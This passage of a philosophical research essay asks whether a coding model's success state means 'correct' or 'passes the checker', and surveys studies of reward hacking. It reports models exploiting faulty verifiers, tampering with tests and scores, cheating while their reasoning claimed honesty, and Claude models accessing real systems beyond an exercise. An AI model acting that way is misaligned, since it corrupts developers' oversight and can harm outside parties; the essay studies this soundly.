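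The designers' purposes can supply that standard for the checker, since it is a tool. They cannot supply one for S, because the model may not have learned what the developers wanted it to learn.

In the solution Kripke finds in Wittgenstein, no fact about the individual determines what she means. People may say that she means plus if her answers agree with theirs in enough cases. By this standard, developers could fairly say that S represents correctness as long as its verdicts match their own, and withdraw the claim when S approves a long program they can see is broken. This is a plausible description of how people talk about models. But a second team that cared only about passing the checker would be equally entitled to describe the same record in its own terms.

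### The case for leaving the content open

Perhaps there is no further fact to find. Quine's best-known argument for this kind of conclusion concerns a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached part of a rabbit" or "momentary stage in the life of a rabbit", since all three are always present together. In *The Inscrutability of Reference*, Williams (2005; not the Williams who wrote about language models) describes how Quine defended the odder translations against an obvious test. The linguist could point to a rabbit on two occasions and ask whether it is the same gavagai. A "yes" seems to rule out momentary stages. But the linguist can compensate by changing another part of the translation. If the local word for "is the same as" is translated as "is a stage of the same animal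 as", the "yes" fits momentary stages too.

Success semantics produced a small case of this. Every submission could be explained by reading S as "correct" and attributing a desire for correct programs, or by reading S as "passes" and attributing a desire to pass. The parallel with Quine is limited, because many possible situations separate correctness from acceptance, whereas none contains a rabbit without its parts, so no experiment could separate his translations. The argument for indeterminacy here has to be that the results of different experiments may conflict, and that every rule for choosing among them either assumes the content or, like physical nearness, favours one for an irrelevant reason.

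Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, asks what accepting such a conclusion would involve for teleosemantics. A state has what Bergman calls an indeterminacy profile, the set of all contents whose conditions it meets, rather than a single content. The profile of a frog's signal includes "a speck is flitting by" and "an insect is flitting by", because both were true when the signal helped frogs eat. It does not include "Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon", so indeterminacy in this sense does not allow a state to mean just anything.

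Bergman argues that a profile can do what a theory requires of a content, which is to provide a standard by which the state can be wrong, make sense of behaviour, and be something that the state indicates. The frog's signal is a better indicator of specks than of insects, but the frog's snapping makes more sense given an insect. We therefore learn more about the signal from a profile that contains both than from either alone. Researchers who name just one are simplifying to suit what they want to explain.

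On this view, the profile of S would include at least "this output is correct", "it passes the original rule", "it passes the current checker" and "it will earn a passing score", since all four held whenever S led to success in training. Bergman also discusses a problem from the philosopher Manolo Martínez that fits S closely. A frog may signal in response to a speck too fast for any frog to catch. No frog ever succeeded in such a case, so past success cannot determine how the signal's rule extends to it, and many rules that give the same result for slower specks give different results for this one. The 12,000-character program is the same kind of case, because the set-up cut it short before the checker saw it.

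Bergman would say that the model could still make a mistake, in a respect, when a bug lets a broken program through. When the long broken program passes, S fails the standard of correctness and meets the other three. S meets two of the four standards after the model rewrites the tests, and only one after it edits the scores. The count puts these three cases in a sensible order, but S also meets just one standard when the checker rejects a working program of 7,000 characters. Few people would think S as badly wrong about a working program as about a broken one with a forged score. Counting standards is therefore not enough, and anyone who weights them is starting to choose a content.

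Developers would lose a plain answer to the question "Was the model wrong?", which they often want because it affects what they do next. If the model mistook a broken program for a working one, better information might help. But if it accurately judged that the program would pass, better information would only make it more accurate at that. Developers can't tell from a profile containing both contents which remedy to try. Bergman also has to loosen the tie between a state's accuracy and its truth, since most philosophers treat truth as all or nothing. This is a minor problem for a frog, but a bigger one for a model that tells a customer the code works.

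Bergman does not extend the view to most beliefs and sentences, which he thinks have determinate contents apart from vagueness. He first used vagueness to make indeterminacy seem respectable, but he now thinks the two are probably different. The rival contents of "tall" would be slightly different heights, whereas those of S are different kinds of property, and whole classes of programs have one but not the other.

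### Would a more natural content win?

David Lewis thought that the world helps to settle such questions. Some properties are natural, meaning that they mark real similarities between things, while others are gerrymandered, such as being green before a certain date and blue afterwards. On Lewis's view, when two interpretations fit the evidence equally well, the one that assigns more natural properties is correct. He held that having a content consists in receiving it from the best interpretation, so naturalness helps to determine what someone means rather than only helping us to guess it. That matters for Kripke's sceptic, who rejects appeals to simplicity on the grounds that simplicity can help to choose between hypotheses only if there is already a fact that they are about.

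As Williams reconstructs the view, physics identifies the perfectly natural properties, and any other property is more natural the shorter its definition in terms of them. Cats and puddles need long definitions, but the gerrymandered alternatives need far longer ones.

This deals well with quus and with the stranger candidates for S. For example, "correct if under 4,000 characters, and otherwise written on a Tuesday" fits everything in training, but it is hard to believe that S means that. Bergman, too, is willing to exclude such contents by appealing to a distinction between natural and unnatural resemblance, without analysing it further.

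Whether correctness or acceptance has the shorter definition depends on the task. For sorting a list, correctness does, because "puts every list in order" is shorter than a description of the checker's tests and its treatment of long programs. For a payroll program, acceptance might, because the specification could fill a book of tax rules while the checker compares a dozen payslips. S also has to cover thousands of tasks, so its correctness content would be something like "meets the specification". Defining what it is to meet a written specification in the language of physics would take an extraordinarily long chain of definitions, while "a certain memory cell holds a 1" would take a much shorter one. Lewis's measure might therefore favour the recorded reward, which its defenders surely would not want. Nobody can carry out the count, and some philosophers, including Bas van Fraassen, deny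 that there is any objective scale of naturalness.

Using what is simple for the network as the standard instead would not determine which of the model's dispositions fix the content of S. Training probably favours whatever a network learns easily, so ease of learning helps to explain which dispositions the model ended up with.

### What the model infers from S

In 1994 Fodor proposed using a thought's inferential relations to answer Quine. If "rabbit" applied to every undetached part of a rabbit, it would apply to a rabbit's ear, and speakers ought to accept that something can be both an ear and a rabbit. They don't, so Fodor concludes that "rabbit" does not mean "undetached rabbit part". Cohen notes that Greg Ray produced examples the test does not cover, and that Gary Gates thinks theories like Fodor's presuppose a solution to Quine's problem that nobody has. Williams treats the ear example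 as a serious challenge for Quine, and builds detailed theories of meaning to see whether compensating changes elsewhere in the theory could meet it.

A comparable test for the coding model would need a second state, B, which occurs when the model finds an input on which its program gives the wrong result. The test resembles the experiment with documents about the length fault, but examines how S combines with the model's other states. S behaves like a judgement of correctness if B always excludes it, even in a model that has information about the fault, and like a judgement about passing if only an expected rejection by the checker excludes it.

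A critic can reinterpret B as well. Within the limits, every input that exposed a fault also meant that the checker would reject the program, so B might mean "the checker will reject this". S and B would then exclude each other on either reading. But Quine's translations preserved the truth of everything the speakers said, whereas this one implies that the model misjudges the checker on every long broken program, despite having been told about the fault. The more states connect with S, the more such errors the critic has to attribute to the model. Inferential role therefore does more to separate correctness from acceptance than to separate rabbits from their parts. It does little to separate correctness from acceptance in a model where S leads only to submission.

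### Once a model can represent the difference

The test with B works best in a model that can already think of a program as broken but likely to pass. This suggests a last reply, that content is indeterminate only in systems too simple to represent the difference. A frog cannot think "speck, but not insect", so perhaps nothing makes its signal about one rather than the other. A person can think "looks like a dog, but is a fox", and few people would say her thought about dogs is indeterminate in this way.

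Like the dispositional view, this leaves open how the model's thought that a program is broken gets its own content. For a language model, one place to look is the text it learned from before RLVR. In that text, programmers complain about tests that miss bugs, report working code that an automatic check has rejected, and describe how someone cheated a grader, so "correct" and "passes the tests" don't always apply to the same programs. Whatever gives the model's states their content at that stage can draw on cases that separate the two, which the later rewards lacked.

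Kripke's sceptic would not accept this as a solution, because the text is also finite and fits other, stranger contents. But that difficulty applies to everyone, including the programmers who wrote the text, as much as to the model. The narrower problem, that training with the checker never separated the two properties, does not arise for states the model acquired from examples that had one property without the other.

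S could inherit a content from these older states if it depended on them in the right way. It might occur only when the model judges that the draft meets the specification, and stop when that judgement changes, whatever the model expects from the checker. Or it might depend in the same way on the model's expectation that the draft will pass. S could also be a newer habit that depends on neither state and responds directly to how a draft looks. In that case, the model's ability to tell correctness from acceptance elsewhere would not settle what S is about. A small network trained only on short programs and their verdicts would have no older states for S to draw on, and it is hard to see what could support the claim that S has a single content in that network.

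## What happens when acceptance and correctness separate

Experiments can partly settle whether S inherits its content from an older judgement of correctness or from an expectation of passing. In 2026 several research groups trained models with faulty checkers, and others recorded what models do when they can interfere with a test. Once training has rewarded a wrong output, acceptance and correctness no longer coincide in that run. The model's later behaviour is then evidence of what such a checker reinforces, but much weaker evidence of what any state represented before the first such reward.

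### How often the two coincide

In the running example, the checker makes no mistakes within the limits on training. Real mathematics checkers do make mistakes, mainly by rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checker errors. It reports that at least 99% of the mathematics answers accepted by rule-based checkers are correct, but that these checkers accept on average only 86% to 93% of correct answers. In one audit of about 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, and most of those were rejected because of language, formatting or notation.

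A checker that rejects correct answers separates "passes the checker" from "is correct", just as a bug that accepts broken code does. Gupta and Joshi mention models that learned to answer in Chinese because their checker rejected answers in English. An answer can be correct in either language, so a model whose only goal was correctness would have had no reason to switch.

Tests for code more often err in the other direction, by accepting wrong programs. In Ray's fuzzing experiments, which feed a checker deliberately altered answers, a code checker with planted faults accepted about 56% of wrong programs. When the faults were repaired step by step, the rate fell from 55% to 26% once the checker stopped accepting printed output, and to zero once it also ran hidden tests. Ray trained no language model, but a simple search that kept and varied high-scoring answers reached an average reward of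 0.97 on the faulty mathematics checker. A strict checker accepted only 15% of the same answers.

Checkers in wide use have similar weaknesses. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) asked three leading models to look for ways to cheat on 1,860 command-line agent tasks from five benchmarks. Without seeing the checkers' code, the models succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. On Terminal Bench 2.0, a popular benchmark, they succeeded on 47 of 89. The models were asked to cheat, so these figures show how many checkers a model can exploit when it tries to, and probably overstate how often ordinary training rewards a wrong result.

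A checker that rarely errs on ordinary outputs can still be exploited in training. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews et al., 2026) describes a checker for agents that carry out tasks in simulated phone apps. On 450 human-labelled runs, 99% of the runs it accepted were successes. But when the team used the first version of the checker for reinforcement learning, an agent learned to exploit it, and they had to add another check. Accuracy on existing agents' runs may not carry over to training, which keeps producing new outputs and favours whichever ones pass.

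### Small effects from weak tests

Rewarding wrong programs does not always teach a model to write more of them. Zhang (2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment, reported in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. Two groups of runs trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 Python tasks, with five seeds and 400 steps each. One group's rewards came from the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other's came from a separate set averaging about 105 per task.

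The group with the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward. On new tasks, which Zhang graded with the larger tests, it scored only 0.20 points lower. The upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the loss Zhang had decided in advance to count as meaningful.

About 15% of the programs rewarded for passing the original tests failed the larger ones. Zhang examined all 2,821 recorded cases and judged that the program was wrong in about 48% of them. The rest failed for other reasons, including faults in the larger tests.

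The share of rewarded failures did not grow during training, even though in about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the larger tests, so only incorrect programs were rewarded. Zhang also trained two other small models for 800 steps and again found no growth, but only one of these comparisons could reliably have detected a modest rise. Most of the persistent errors were present before training. For 9 of the 11 kinds of error that Zhang checked, the same wrong output appeared at least as often in the untrained models' accepted failures as in those of the trained models.

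We can learn little about S from these rewarded errors, because the programs read like honest attempts and a model this small probably could not tell that they were wrong. The errors were also much more common on tasks that an audit before training had flagged as leaky, where 46% of rewarded programs failed the larger tests, compared with 2% on the other tasks. So within a single run, acceptance and correctness can almost always coincide on some tasks and often separate on others, and S may have to cover both.

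### When rewarded errors take over

Moya and colleagues worked out when rewarded errors do reduce correctness. Let p be the share of answers that the checker accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a right answer, the share of right answers is p(1 − q). Under exact-gradient training p never falls, and correctness declines whenever

p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

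Suppose p, the share of answers the checker accepts, rises from 0.5 to 0.8, while q, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The average reward rises by 0.3, but the share of correct answers falls from 0.40 to 0.32. In simulations with a simple policy, acceptance and correctness both improved when 10% of accepted answers were initially wrong, but correctness fell throughout when half were initially wrong.

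An experiment with the language model Qwen2-0.5B produced an extreme case. The model had to replace every digit in a sequence, but the checker examined only the last two. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. A correction that used independent checks of a quarter of the accepted answers raised correctness to 95.2%.

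Moya and colleagues had first trained the model on a mixture of examples that included such errors, so reinforcement learning amplified a behavior the model had already learned. The result also does not show that the model represented the checker, because a model with a habit of copying hints would produce the same answers without representing which digits the checker reads.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a trick that developed during training. The model reads descriptions of several trains and has to write a general rule for which ones go east, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker tests only whether the rule sorts those trains correctly, so a list that names each eastbound train also passes. The rule and the list are true of exactly the same trains, as in the example of creatures with hearts and creatures with kidneys.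 Helff and colleagues told the two apart by renaming the trains, which makes the list fail but not the rule.

Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained for about 500 steps, one with rewards from the original checker and the other with rewards from a stricter checker that renamed the trains. With the original checker, the reward and the score after renaming rose together until about step 250, then separated, ending about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero.

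Finished models varied widely. On 1,000 of these tasks, GPT-5 nano gave 368 answers that passed only before the renaming, and GPT-5 gave four. GPT-5 mini gave more than 80 at its highest reasoning setting and none at its lowest. The models trained without RLVR gave none. Two Olmo 3 models trained with RLVR also gave none, but a version with longer RLVR training gave 13. Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, so the differences between finished models are weaker evidence that a lax checker causes the shortcut than their controlled comparison is.

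### An exact score alongside a faulty one

Most of these experiments use tests or a person's judgement as the standard of correctness. Arunkumar and colleagues instead chose a task in which a program can compute the true score. The model explains why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request, citing some of the request's ten features. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can work out exactly which features mattered. A good explanation cites the features that settled the decision and few others.

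They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each of seven degraded checkers, while the exact checker scored every output without affecting the rewards. Before this training, the model scored 0.731 on the exact checker. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two seeds.

| Checker that supplied the reward | Exact score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact checker | 0.838, 0.905 |
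| Rewards any set of features that is enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Rewards relevant features and ignores irrelevant ones | 0.692 |
| Rewards only the right decision | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature with probability 15% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Cannot distinguish some related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses a copy of the policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Uses a language model to identify the cited features | 0.865 |

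At the end of training, the first seed's explanations averaged 0.940 under the checker that rewarded any sufficient set, although their exact score had fallen to 0.667. The model had learned to cite extra features, which this checker could not penalise. When the reward depended only on the decision, almost every answer soon earned the maximum, and 137 of the 150 steps gave the model nothing to learn from.

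The last three checkers in the table did little or no harm. They sometimes gave the wrong score, but they ranked most explanations correctly, and the training algorithm depends mainly on the ranking. A model can therefore train on a checker that is sometimes wrong without showing clear signs of having learned its errors.

The damage recurred in all ten further runs, which used different software and in some cases another model, but it was smaller. Training with the checker that rewarded any sufficient set always produced a lower exact score than training with the exact checker, by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.218 in the original experiment. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for why the gap was smaller, and none accounted for it.

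Gupta and Joshi conclude that how often a checker errs matters less than whether the model can find and repeat the error. In arithmetic experiments they describe, a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Models did not learn to exploit a similar error that occurred only half the time. This conclusion fits Zhang's result, in which each wrong program exploited a gap in one task's tests, and the case of the model that could copy a hint from every prompt.

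Copying a hint, listing trains and adding features could all be habits that involve no representation of a checker, like the trash-grabbing routine in Turner's example.

### When models can interfere with the test

In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat in the company's coding environments also behaved badly in unrelated tests. The researchers had described the cheats to the models, either in the prompt or in invented documents used in an earlier stage of training. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available models and software in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

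The experiments used four models with between 7 and 120 billion parameters, and environments with three deliberate weaknesses that let a program pass without solving the problem. In one version, the prompt described the weaknesses and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them under most training settings. In the other version, the models' only information about the weaknesses came from about 70,000 invented documents. Both Olmo models learned to use the weaknesses, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

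Wider misconduct was much less consistent. One Olmo run framed a colleague 65% of the time in a test of that behaviour, but its rates on three other tests were between 2.5% and 5.5%. For two of the four models, the overall misconduct score had already risen after the invented documents, before any reinforcement learning, so the rewards for cheating cannot fully explain the misconduct. Golechha and colleagues also compared their models with versions that had the same training with the weaknesses disabled, and one of those versions drifted slightly towards misconduct as well.

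The models in this experiment learned about the weaknesses first and then earned rewards for using them. Their later cheating shows that training can overcome an explicit request not to cheat, but not how the models would have treated the weaknesses before any reward, when the two contents still coincided.

When a training penalty kept models close to their starting point, some also cheated while their written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. What a model writes therefore isn't reliable evidence of whether it recognised that a program was broken but would pass.

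Models do not always learn to tamper when they have the chance. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which only two of eight models learned through reinforcement learning alone to alter the checker. In another study, one model's first tries at tampering failed, and it went back to ordinary answers for a while before succeeding. By the end it was tampering in 99.9% of attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. This pattern was most common when honest answers seldom earned a reward.

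Models can start thinking about graders without planted weaknesses. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studied OpenAI's o3 and newer models. During some capabilities training, the models began to reason more about how a task was graded or overseen, and the increase appeared in games as well as in tests of ability and alignment. This result and the contrastive-belief experiment of Højmark and colleagues both suggest that some models have the concepts needed to represent a draft as passing.

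### Acting outside the test environment

Anthropic's 2026 assessment covers four security incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems outside a test environment. Their task in the exercises was to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

These incidents separate success from staying within the exercise, but not acceptance from correctness, because retrieving the right secret would have counted as success by either standard. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, and in some cases they tried to stop it.

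In follow-up experiments that are more relevant to our question, Anthropic's researchers restarted the models from fixed points in the recorded runs and edited the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 continued when given clearer evidence that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had already accepted that its target was a real company, but it attacked much less often when added clues showed that nobody had authorised the attack. In a simulated replication of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

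During the incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Separate copies, which saw each piece of evidence without the preceding events, were much more likely to judge that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on the model's statements. An experiment on S would face the same problem, because it has to establish that the model recognises both that a program is broken and that it will pass the checker.

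### A test of the first encounter

A cleaner experiment would ensure that no wrong output ever earned a reward, and then record what the model did when it first met one that would pass. It could have four steps:

1. Train a model under limits that make it impossible for acceptance and correctness to diverge.
2. Freeze its weights.
3. Lift a limit and give the model a case in which the two diverge, with enough information to recognise this.
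4. Record whether S occurs and what the model submits, before the model receives a verdict.

For small tasks, researchers could prove that the first step had succeeded. Suppose every task asks for a function of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The checker can run each program on all 10,000 possible inputs and compare each result with the specification. No wrong program can then earn a reward, provided that the model cannot reach the checker or the scores and that each program runs in isolation under a time limit fixed in the specification. The developers could then add a fault that affects only programs above a certain length, and keep training below that length.

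A model with frozen weights and no saved notes encounters a surprising case for the first time in every new session. Researchers could therefore repeat the first encounter hundreds of times and vary how the model learns of the fault. They couldn't do this with a person, who can encounter the case for the first time only once.

The counterfactuals would need to include both broken programs that pass the checker and working programs that fail it. Tests on separate copies of the model could first show whether it can tell that a program is broken and predict the checker's verdict. If S then occurred with 90% of the broken programs that pass and 10% of the working programs that fail, it would be behaving like a judgement that the checker will accept the program. The reverse result would be evidence that S is a judgement of correctness. If S occurred equally often with both, it might only mark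 a draft as ready to submit, or respond to how the code looks.

Researchers would have to identify S before the encounter, because someone who chose it afterwards could get either result. Many patterns in a network's internal numbers could match the correct programs in training equally well, and some would probably respond differently to the new cases. Researchers could choose in advance the pattern that most affects submission when they alter it within the limits.

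The model from before reinforcement learning should take the same test. If it already had S and reacted the same way, its earlier training would explain the reaction. The encounter is also "first" only in relation to the rewards, because almost any language model has read about programs that pass their tests but do not work.

None of the studies described here carries out all four steps. The stricter run by Helff and colleagues comes nearest to the first step, because a list of trains could not earn a reward that depended on the renamed trains. They also scored that model's answers with the original checker and found almost no gap. However, they did this during training and did not tell the model that a list would now pass, so the result shows only that it did not produce lists unprompted. They could get closer to the full test by freezing that model, telling it about the laxer checker and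 giving it new tasks.

Golechha and colleagues also trained their comparison models without working cheats, although the contest tests may still have accepted some wrong programs. They then tested these models for wider misconduct, but did not offer them the cheats that the other models had used. Anthropic's restarted runs kept the weights fixed and changed the evidence, but nobody had restricted the models' long and varied training histories for this purpose.

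For the third step and part of the fourth, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a way to plant shortcuts in an existing task, with a fixed rule that detects every use of one. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies a similar method to command-line tasks. Neither method needs a person or another model to judge whether cheating occurred. But a model may leave a shortcut unused because it never noticed it, and a record of its actions does not show whether S occurred.

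A well-equipped laboratory could do the training, since each run by Helff and colleagues took about 48 hours on 64 processors. Finding S is likely to be harder, because the researchers would have to use only drafts on which correctness and acceptance agree.
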